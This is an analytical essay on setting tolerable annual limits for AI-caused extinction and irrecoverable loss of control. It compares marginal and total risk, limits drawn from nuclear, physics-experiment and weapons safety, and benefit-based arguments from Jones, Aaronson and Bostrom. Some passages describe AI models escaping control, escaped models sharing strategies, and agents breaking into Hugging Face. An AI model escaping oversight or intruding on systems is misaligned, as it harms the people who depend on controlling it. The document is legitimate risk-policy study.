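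This reasoning partly holds for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, a second may add little risk. But Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both.

It is much weaker for loss of control, because each model adds its own danger and nobody has to choose between them. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, a second like it could bring the total to about 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, making them harder to control together than separately.

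Suppose one of the five developers from the earlier example runs at 100 times its share:

| What the other four do | Their combined risk per year | World total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 20 in a million |
| Keep to their shares | 0.8 in a million | 20.8 in a million |
| Run at 100 times their shares too | 80 in a million | 100 in a million |

The four are right that extra caution on their part would achieve little, since even if they all shut down, the total would fall by only 4%. But this doesn't justify relaxing, because the total would be almost five times as high if they all copied the rule-breaker.

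### When the margin is small because the total is large

Some risks cannot simply be added together. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with between three and ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply to the post gives a counterexample in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone. The first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe, in which case it prevents any later disaster. The table extends the commenter's figures to a single developer.

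| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds far less than a third of the total. The post's author accepted the point and added a footnote. It also mentions that risks from similar technology tend to occur together and that developers may take more chances when they have more competitors.

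The example is a better argument against marginal risk than for it. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to add only 2.9 points to the risk the other two already pose. Together that makes 8.6 points, leaving about 81 that no developer has to answer for. Marginal risk is most misleading when the danger is greatest. With tiny risks the gap nearly disappears, because three developers who each pose a risk of 1 in 5 million also each add almost exactly that much.

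Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have become ill even without the exposure there. Some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold all five operators liable.

### When the baseline moves

A competitor baseline also changes with each release. Suppose a new model may be up to 20% riskier than the riskiest one already in service, and the first model carries a risk of 1 in 20 million per year. After 20 releases that each use the full margin, and so all pass, the newest model carries a risk of about 1 in 520,000 per year. That is 38 times the starting risk and nearly twice the limit for the whole world in the earlier example. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of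 such exponential growth when existing models serve as the baseline. It particularly opposes justifying an open-weight release by comparison with the developer's previous one.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the objection in general terms. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, and a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Against a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers who use different baselines may get a false sense of safety, and list measuring the risk that accumulates across the industry as an open problem.

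European transport regulators use a comparative rule without the same drift. Under a French principle known as GAMAB, meaning "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline can therefore stay level or improve. With a competitor baseline, the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. (GAMAB does not limit the total either, if the number of systems grows.)

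OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is only a partial answer, because a developer could keep it while being only slightly safer than the worst company in the industry. A fixed pre-AI baseline is a better answer. However, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss of control has no baseline without AI in the usual sense, because the harm requires an AI system. The pre-AI risk is zero, so the marginal risk of all AI is the world-year total.

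An AI regulator could still use marginal risk within a fixed total, as the NRC does with changes to existing plants. It could consider a model that adds 0.05 in a million when the world total is 0.9 in a million, but refuse the same model when the total is 1.2 in a million. To calculate the total, it would need every developer to supply risk figures that it could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it reviewed below 25% on defining risk tolerances that outsiders can verify.

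## Which limits have been proposed by comparison with other hazards?

The best-known comparison comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. According to Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell argued in December 2025 that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His limit covers extinction, and nobody appears to have proposed a number for irrecoverable loss of control.

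Russell's starting figure of 1 in 10 million is much stricter than the American ceilings of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. In February 2026 he attributed his figure to European plants (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). If he had started from the American core damage ceiling and again made extinction 10 to 100 times rarer, he would have got 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

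The two limits also have different units. A meltdown limit normally applies to one reactor, while a limit on extinction has to cover the whole world. If each of the roughly 400 reactors operating worldwide had a 1-in-10-million chance of a meltdown per year, there would be one somewhere about every 25,000 years. Russell's limit on extinction is 4,000 to 40,000 times stricter than that worldwide rate.

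Differences in units probably also explain why his statements about the size of the gap vary so much. In December he said that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. In February he said "a factor of 10 to 50 million", which implies a risk of 10% to 50% per year if the limit is 1 in 100 million. The 10% to 70% estimates he quoted from AI executives and engineers were chances of a catastrophe with no time period given. A 25% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.3% per year, or roughly 300,000 times the looser end of his limit.

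It is unclear how he would apply an annual figure. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (September 2026), he called for a barrier that an AI system could cross only after its developer had demonstrated the necessary safety properties, as with a new aircraft. This would check each release but would not by itself limit the total risk per year.

### Scaling by deaths

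Russell did not explain why extinction should be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. One way to test the ratio is to require equal expected deaths (deaths multiplied by probability) from both. Suppose a meltdown would kill 10,000 people. At 1 in 10 million per year, that is 0.001 expected deaths per year. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 800,000 times as many, so the matching limit is about 1 in 8 trillion per year. *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, by Gilman, gives Russell's figure for Chernobyl as about 4,000 deaths, which would lower the matching limit to 1 in 20 trillion. Russell's limit allows 8 to 80 expected deaths per year from extinction, at least 8,000 times the number allowed from a meltdown.

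Comparing risks to one person gives the opposite result. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. The American objective limits a reactor neighbour's risk of prompt death to 1 in 2 million per year. Applied to everyone on Earth, it would allow a risk of extinction 50 to 500 times higher than Russell's limit. The British "unacceptable" level of 1 in 10,000 per year would allow an even higher risk.

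The main question is whether a regulator should consider only each person's risk or also how many people would die together. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 2 million per year, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year, more than any regulator would knowingly allow from one technology without a strong justification.

The closest published treatment of this problem concerns physics experiments. Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this, one group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, which it called safe.

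Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that such a bound allows an expected toll of up to 120 deaths, and argued that no government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also relied on risk aversion, the principle that people should treat a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as the certain loss of the average amount. On that view, a limit based on equal expected deaths is the loosest that anyone could defend. A risk is negligible only if the expected toll is well below one death, which for the 6 billion people then alive meant a chance well below 1 in 6 billion per experiment.

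Russell's limit looks lenient by that standard. A risk of 1 in 100 million per year adds up to 1 in 10 million over ten years, five times the bound that Kent rejected.

Kent then compared the collider with British policy on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in a million per year. A typical accident would have killed about five people, so the equivalent limit for an accident that killed everyone on Earth is about 1 in a quadrillion, or 10^−15, per year. Kent also made a rough allowance for future generations. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century, extinction today would prevent 10^17 lives, about ten million times the number alive now. The limit would then be 1 in 10 sextillion, or 10^−22, per year. He called this allowance controversial because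 it is unclear who bears the loss when people never come into existence.

Kent's calculations leave out the benefits of the experiment. He thought this objection only partly fair, because a benefit might justify a risk but could not make it negligible.

Kent was also concerned about who judges what is safe. Another group of physicists, who assessed the collider at Brookhaven's request, first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the comment after he criticised it. He recommended agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and involving experts with no stake in the experiment.

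### Curves that tighten with the death toll

Regulators of dangerous industries often use a societal risk curve, which sets a separate limit for each size of accident. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually define fatality limits with several pairs of likelihood and severity, not a single value. The horizontal axis of such a diagram shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. An operator must keep its own estimates below the line. Many of the lines have the form

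F = C / N^a

where C sets the overall strictness and a sets how fast the limit tightens. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, which is close to the equal-deaths rule. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare.

The Netherlands has long used a guide value for sites that handle dangerous substances that sets a to 2, so that F is 0.001/N² per year. The extra strictness for large accidents reflects a view that one accident with a thousand deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with ten deaths each. Hong Kong uses 0.001/N. British regulators treat an accident with at least 50 deaths as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 per year, and analysts usually extend this limit to other sizes in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. All three limits apply to one site or activity. The last column of the table applies the same formulas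 to events far larger than the accidents they were written for.

| Rule | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| Hong Kong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 trillion |
| Netherlands | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 64 sextillion |

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a size these regulators had in mind, the limits differ by a factor of 10,000. At 8 billion deaths they differ by a factor of 80 billion, because the lines have slightly different slopes and the gap between them widens with every tenfold increase in deaths. Hong Kong's line stops at 1,000 deaths, so its guideline gives no tolerable frequency for anything larger.

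The Dutch result, 1 in 64 sextillion per year, is too low to use as a limit. Over a period as long as the age of the universe, it would add up to a chance of about 1 in 5 trillion. To meet it, a developer whose AI model made one serious attempt to escape control each year would need six safeguards that each failed once in 10,000 attempts and never failed for a shared reason. Any argument that a developer had achieved this would have a far greater chance of being wrong than 1 in 64 sextillion.

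The choice of reference hazard affects the limit as much as the slope does. American bridge designers aim for roughly a 1-in-4,300 chance of structural failure over 75 years, or about 1 in 320,000 per year. If a collapse kills ten people, setting expected deaths equal would limit extinction to about 1 in 260 trillion per year, some 30 times stricter than the limit derived from a 10,000-death meltdown. The bridge standard is this strict because engineers can meet it at a reasonable cost, not because bridges are more dangerous than reactors.

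### The army's limit on accidental nuclear explosions

In the 1950s the US military had to decide what probability of an accidental nuclear explosion on American soil was acceptable. The surviving document, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), relied on a 1955 Army study. That study matched the major US disasters of the previous fifty years with nuclear weapons that would cause similar deaths and property damage. The Army reasoned that the nation had survived earthquakes, floods and tornadoes and could survive nuclear accidents that happened about as often.

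The peacetime limits were about a tenth of the natural rate, at 1 in 100,000 per year for explosions above 10 megatons and 1 in 125 per year for explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons. This is an early example of a limit that loosens as the harm gets smaller. The study acknowledged that the comparison is weak in one respect, because people tend to accept natural disasters as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame a nuclear accident on "irresponsible" military men and scientists.

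The 1957 study then divided the national limit among individual weapons, much as a world budget for AI would have to be divided among models:

limit per weapon = national limit per year × years in the stockpile ÷ number of weapons

If a stockpile of 1,000 weapons (an invented number) has a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year and each weapon lasts ten years, each may have a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding by accident in its life. The study recommended 1 in 10 million as a design goal for all weapons and all causes, including human error and sabotage. Based on a guess that component failures would cause about a tenth of accidents, it set a stricter target of 1 in 100 million for those failures.

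However, if the goal led to "a militarily unusable weapon", the limit for larger weapons that were ready for use could rise to 1 in 50,000, which is 200 times looser. Developers of useful but dangerous AI models might similarly press a regulator to loosen its limit.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who has studied the risk of nuclear war, applied the method to deliberate nuclear explosions. His *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* puts the American death toll from natural disasters at about 500 a year and treats a nuclear risk as acceptable if its expected toll is no higher. The limit would then be 1 in 200 per year for a terrorist bomb that killed 100,000 people and 1 in 200,000 per year for an all-out nuclear war that killed 100 million Americans. Hellman did not necessarily endorse this standard of acceptable risk. In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, he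 estimated that the actual risk of full-scale nuclear war was at least 100 times the limit for all-out war.

Hellman seems to have made the rule too loose by a factor of ten. The 1957 study describes the peacetime limits as one-tenth of the natural rate, but he assumed that the Army had allowed as many deaths from accidents as from natural disasters. He was puzzled that the limit for the largest weapons then implied 50 million deaths per explosion. At one-tenth of the natural rate, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year, which implies a more plausible 5 million per explosion. With this correction, his limit for all-out war would be 1 in 2 million per year.

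For an event that killed all of the roughly 340 million Americans, the method would give a limit of about 1 in 700,000 per year in Hellman's version and 1 in 7 million in the stricter one. Both are looser than Russell's limit. As Hellman pointed out, anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths would want a lower limit.

### A thousandth of the natural risk of extinction

Applying the NRC's 0.1% rule for a reactor's neighbours to extinction from AI would limit that risk to 0.1% of the risk of natural extinction. No regulator or researcher appears to have proposed the resulting figures, which only illustrate the method.

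*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural risk of extinction could be, using only the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be exp(−200,000/14,000), or less than 1 in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

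Taking 0.1% of 1 in 87,000 gives a limit of 1 in 87 million per year, close to the looser end of Russell's range. If the calculation instead uses the longer record of the human genus, *Homo*, and that record is 2 million years long, the background is below about 1 in 870,000 and the limit is 1 in 870 million, close to the stricter end. The two methods share no assumptions, so their agreement is a coincidence and doesn't make either figure more reliable.

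One problem is that the published figures are upper bounds, so the real background risk, and 0.1% of it, may be far lower. For example, Kent cites an estimate that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and puts the resulting risk of human extinction at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year. A limit of 0.1% of that would be 1 in 100 billion to 1 in a trillion per year.

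Including human-caused risks in the background can loosen the limit. The NRC's figure for accidental deaths includes car crashes and other human causes, so applying its method to AI might mean counting nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Toby Ord put the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. That is about 1 in 550 per year, so a limit of 0.1% of the background would be about 1 in 550,000 per year. But Ord's total includes AI, so the rule would allow AI to add more risk as it became more dangerous.

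Kent's main objection applies to any version of this comparison. Some physicists at Brookhaven and the European laboratory CERN had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the natural risk of about 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not normally justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. He added that asteroid impacts may be avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids. The 0.1% rule addresses part of this objection by permitting only a small addition, but the commissioners chose that percentage for the neighbours of power plants, who also get electricity.

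The survival record shows that no natural disaster has killed everyone, but it is also weak evidence of how modern civilisation would cope with one. No natural process has taken control of human affairs away from people while leaving them alive, so the natural background rate of irrecoverable loss of control is zero. A limit set at 0.1% of that rate would allow no risk at all.

### The proposed values

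The table collects the limits that people have actually proposed or reported, with the reason for each. Only Russell's concerns AI.

| Event | Limit | Per | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Year | Russell, in Whitworth | Must be stricter than a meltdown limit of 1 in 10 million |
| Destruction of life on Earth by the first atomic bomb tests | 3 in a million | Not stated | Arthur Compton, in Kent | None recorded |
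| Destruction of the Earth by a physics experiment | Well below 1 in 6 billion | Experiment | Kent | Expected deaths well below one |
| The same | Well below 1 in a quadrillion | Year | Kent | Consistent with British radiation policy |
| The same, counting future lives | Well below 1 in 10 sextillion | Year | Kent | Ten million times as many lives lost |
| Any artificial extinction | 1 in a billion | Year | Physicists, in Kent, who rejects it | Below the risk from asteroids |
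| Accidental US nuclear explosion above 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | Year, whole country | US Army, in Armed Forces Special Weapons Project | A tenth of the rate of equally destructive natural disasters |
| Accidental explosion of one weapon | 1 in 10 million | Weapon, over its stockpile life | Armed Forces Special Weapons Project | Share of the national limit |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 in 200,000 | Year | Hellman | No more expected American deaths than from natural disasters |

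Compton, who helped lead the wartime bomb project, is the only person in the table who reportedly used his figure to make a decision. In an interview published in 1959, he said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. A 3 in a million chance of killing everyone alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion people, amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

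### From extinction back to loss of control

Limits on extinction are not yet limits on irrecoverable loss of control, because people might lose control permanently and survive. The connection is the chance that extinction follows:

limit on loss of control = limit on extinction ÷ chance of extinction after loss of control

A limit on irrecoverable loss of control can be calculated by dividing a limit on extinction by the probability that extinction follows. If extinction always follows, the two limits are equal. If it follows one time in ten, a limit on extinction of 1 in 100 million per year would allow irrecoverable loss of control at 1 in 10 million per year. The NRC's ceiling for large early releases relates to its objective for prompt death in the same way.

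This makes the limit depend on something nobody has observed. Koessler and colleagues note that potentially harmful events are usually easier to estimate than the final harm, but that setting a limit on them is even more complicated. The chance of extinction also depends on how far ahead one looks. Russell, in his interview with Whitworth, compared a future with AI systems more powerful than people to a plane that takes off and never lands. If people who had lost control faced a 1% chance of extinction each year, the cumulative chance would be about 63% after a century and more than 99% after five centuries.

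The formula also counts a future in which humans survive without control as harmless. Most people would disagree, although they might disagree about how bad it would be. A regulator could give such a future a weight w, where 0 means harmless and 1 means as bad as extinction. If q is the chance of extinction after loss of control, the limit becomes

limit on extinction ÷ (q + (1 − q) × w)

Here is the result for a limit on extinction of 1 in 100 million per year.

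| Chance that extinction follows | Survival without control counts as harmless | Survival without control counts as half as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 75 million |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 55 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 50 million |

With a weight of one half, the limit loosens by at most a factor of two, however unlikely extinction is. The weight is a value judgment, so a regulator could choose it without forecasting what an uncontrolled AI system would do. The weight therefore seems a better basis for the limit than a guess about how likely extinction is.

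AI could also cause extinction without any loss of control, for example if a terrorist used a model to design a pandemic. If loss of control gets half of the total allowance for extinction from AI, every figure in the table becomes twice as strict.

### A looser limit for events people can recover from

There is a good case for a separate limit on recoverable losses of control, such as the Bounded kind described by Stix and colleagues, where people contain the system after great damage. Russell has urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as reported in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Aviation already does this. The FAA's guidance allows a failure that would seriously or fatally injure a few people to be up to 100 times as frequent as one that would destroy the aircraft.

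A regulator could also eventually check such a limit by counting, since recoverable events can happen more than once.

Setting the looser figure by expected deaths would work badly. Russell's limit on extinction allows 8 to 80 expected deaths a year. The same allowance would permit a disaster that killed 4,000 people, his estimate for Chernobyl, every 50 to 500 years, yet his argument starts from a meltdown limit of 1 in 10 million. For a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which he says killed 20 million, it would permit a probability of 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2.5 million per year.

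A better method would start from the probability that a recoverable event becomes irrecoverable. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the limit on irrecoverable loss is 1 in 100 million per year, recoverable events cannot be more frequent than 1 in 100,000 per year. If people contain only nine out of ten recoverable events, the limit on those events falls to 1 in 10 million per year. A regulator would then compare this limit with the one that the direct harm would justify and use the stricter one.

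A limit of 1 in 100 million per year on irrecoverable loss of control would already be hard to meet. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people regained control, so the event was recoverable. If similar break-ins happened once a year, each could have at most a 1-in-100-million chance of becoming irrecoverable. Minor incidents vary widely in how close they come to disaster, so a regulator would need several classes of recoverable event, with stricter limits for events in which the system is harder to contain.

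Russell told Whitworth that the head of one AI company regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best outcome to hope for, because nothing less would make governments regulate. This is not a reason to loosen the limit, because a model that causes a recoverable disaster may have the same fault that could cause an irrecoverable one. A developer whose model caused a recoverable disaster would have to raise its estimate for both kinds.

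## How much risk would the benefits of AI justify?

Limits copied from other hazards leave out what people would get in return for the risk. A patient with a failing heart may sensibly agree to an operation with a 1-in-50 chance of killing her, a risk no regulator would let a power plant impose on its neighbours. Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI, and the chances of extinction they would accept range from about 2% to 97%. These figures are total risks from one decision to go ahead, so they must be converted to annual rates before they can be compared with a limit such as Russell's.

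### Ten percent growth and a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, each year of use raises consumption (what the average person spends) by 10% and carries a constant chance of extinction. The model treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, and if humanity survives, consumption stays at its new level forever.

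Comparing the two requires a price for life in terms of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. If a year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so the society should go ahead. If the chance is 2%, the loss is 12% and the society should never start. In general, another year is worthwhile as long as

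chance of extinction per year of use < growth per year ÷ value of a year of life

where the value of life is a multiple of consumption. The highest acceptable risk at the start is therefore 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% per year of use.

The limit tightens as people get richer, because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. How quickly it tightens depends on a number that economists call γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value to someone who already has a lot. Jones's results for a 1% risk per year are:

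| γ | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones says the 1% and 2% risks are "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

### Why the curvature of utility decides the answer

Utility is an economist's score for how well off someone is. Suppose death scores 0 and the average American life today scores 6. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 points. With γ at 2, every doubling only halves the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7.

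| Consumption | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as high | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as high | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 7 |

If γ is 2, an average American already has six of the seven points of utility that any amount of money could provide. Accepting a risk of extinction means possibly losing all six to gain at most one, so a chance of extinction above 1 in 7 is never worth taking, even for unlimited wealth. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this last result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

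### Longer lives

Jones's second model concerns a single decision with a one-off risk. A society compares the value of its whole future with and without AI, and the highest risk it should accept is

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI)

With γ at 2 and ordinary growth of 2% a year, the future without AI is worth 325 units, each equal to a year of present consumption. Growth of 10% a year would raise that to about 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. Unlimited consumption starting immediately would raise it to only 350, so the highest acceptable risk would be 7.1%.

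AI might also help people live longer. Jones considered a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

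Longer lives raise the limit so much because, in this model, extra years do not lose value the way extra money does. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units". If each person lives twice as long and later years count fully, a future with AI is worth twice as much, and a planner would accept up to a 50% chance of losing it.

Jones counts everyone alive in each future year, including people not yet born, but gives later years less weight. Reducing that discount makes extinction a greater loss. If AI brings unlimited consumption but not longer lives, a lower discount rate cuts the limit on acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and the limit approaches zero as the discount disappears. But if AI also lengthens lives, the lower rate raises the limit above 90%, because all those future people would live longer.

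### Paying to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that sum would justify spending about 5% of national output a year, if the spending works well enough. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% a year is justified even when future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

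This method puts a dollar value on reducing risk but does not set a maximum acceptable risk. At $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion across the United States. A regulator could require developers to adopt any safeguard that achieves this reduction for less than that, much as British operators must keep reducing a tolerable risk until further precautions cost too much.

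Only part of the risk Jones considers comes from loss of control. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones is concerned with two disasters: a weapon such as an engineered virus in the wrong hands, and a superhuman AI that wipes people out.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined someone's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. This figure is a personal preference, not a calculated result, and the benefit it covers is knowledge rather than wealth or longer life.

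Some readers took Scott Aaronson's 2% figure as his estimate of the danger, not the risk he would accept. He separated the two in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but there he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with "extreme caution".

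### Surgery for a fatal condition

The highest figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without it, after about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases expected lifespan if

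(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of extinction below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Discounting later years at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom calls medium, reduces the 97% to about 44%. He also models people who value their later years less than their earlier ones, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

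Nick Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work and adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he would not argue that counting only living people is the correct stance.

The argument is even more permissive for irrecoverable loss of control. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Because he counts only the length and quality of people's lives, the tolerable chance of launching such a system could plausibly be as high as 100% on his assumptions. If losing control is itself a serious harm, the limit has to be lower.

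### From one-off totals to annual rates

Suppose a society accepts a total risk P, spread evenly over T years. The matching chance per year is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Jones's 1-in-3 chance over 40 years converts to 1% a year, the rate he began with. The table gives annual rates for the other totals over two periods.

| Argument | Whose interests count | One-off risk accepted | Per year, over 10 years | Per year, over 40 years |
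|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 3 | Everyone, later years discounted | 1.9% | 1 in 520 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Aaronson, answers to great questions | His own preference | 2% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | Everyone, later years discounted | 4.9% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 800 |
| Jones, the same with longer lives | Everyone, later years discounted | 29% | 1 in 30 | 1 in 120 |
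| Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | People alive now | 33% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 |
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives | People alive now | 97% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 12 |

Even the strictest entry, 1 in 2,100 per year, is almost 50,000 times the looser end of Russell's range. The entries are also totals for the whole world, which would have to be divided among all models.

A benefit argument justifies a fixed total risk, so the annual rate can apply only for the period used to calculate it. A rate of 1 in 800 per year adds up to 4.9% over 40 years, but to 22% if it continues for 200. The conversion from a total to an annual rate is also only approximate, because a disaster after thirty years would be less bad than one at the start, since people would already have had thirty years of the benefits.

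### Consent

Unlike a patient choosing surgery, the 8 billion people who would share the risk from AI have not been asked whether they accept it, and a gamble that is good for them on average may be bad for many of them. With γ at 2, Jones's rule would let someone with half the average American's consumption accept a risk of up to 4% per year of use, but someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8%. Bostrom similarly expects people who are old, sick or poor to gain most from an early launch, but there can be only one launch decision for everyone.

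Aaronson replies that nobody authorised the printing press, electricity or the Internet either, and asks by what right anyone could now take AI away. This is a fair point about ordinary disruption but a weaker one about extinction, because societies could correct their mistakes with those earlier technologies. Bostrom's stronger reply is that about 170,000 people die every day, and they have not consented to a delay that might deprive them of a cure.

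Governments impose risks on people who have not individually agreed to them, but they do so through public institutions that can be held to account. No such institution represents everyone whom AI could affect. Governments also limit the risks they impose. For a reactor's neighbours, for example, the American objective allows only a 0.1% addition to existing risks.

People who decide for others can also misjudge them. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers underestimated this reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value longer lives, but it is also a reason to doubt that a developer knows what risks the public would take.

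Asking people directly would be better, though the wording could matter a lot. A 1% risk of extinction each year for 40 years is about the same as a 1-in-3 chance over the whole period, but the second sounds much worse. A useful question would also state the benefit and the alternatives, including waiting.

### Waiting instead of refusing

Jones's second model assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. A society that can wait has less reason to accept a high risk. With γ at 2 and no effect on lifespan, a ten-year delay would still preserve about two-thirds of the gain from faster growth. If ten years of work could eliminate the risk, launching immediately would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 1.6%, compared with 4.9% when the choice is now or never. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling.

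*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), which extends Jones's model, found that growth from other sources also weakens the case for accepting a high risk. A 2025 correction to Houlden's code showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

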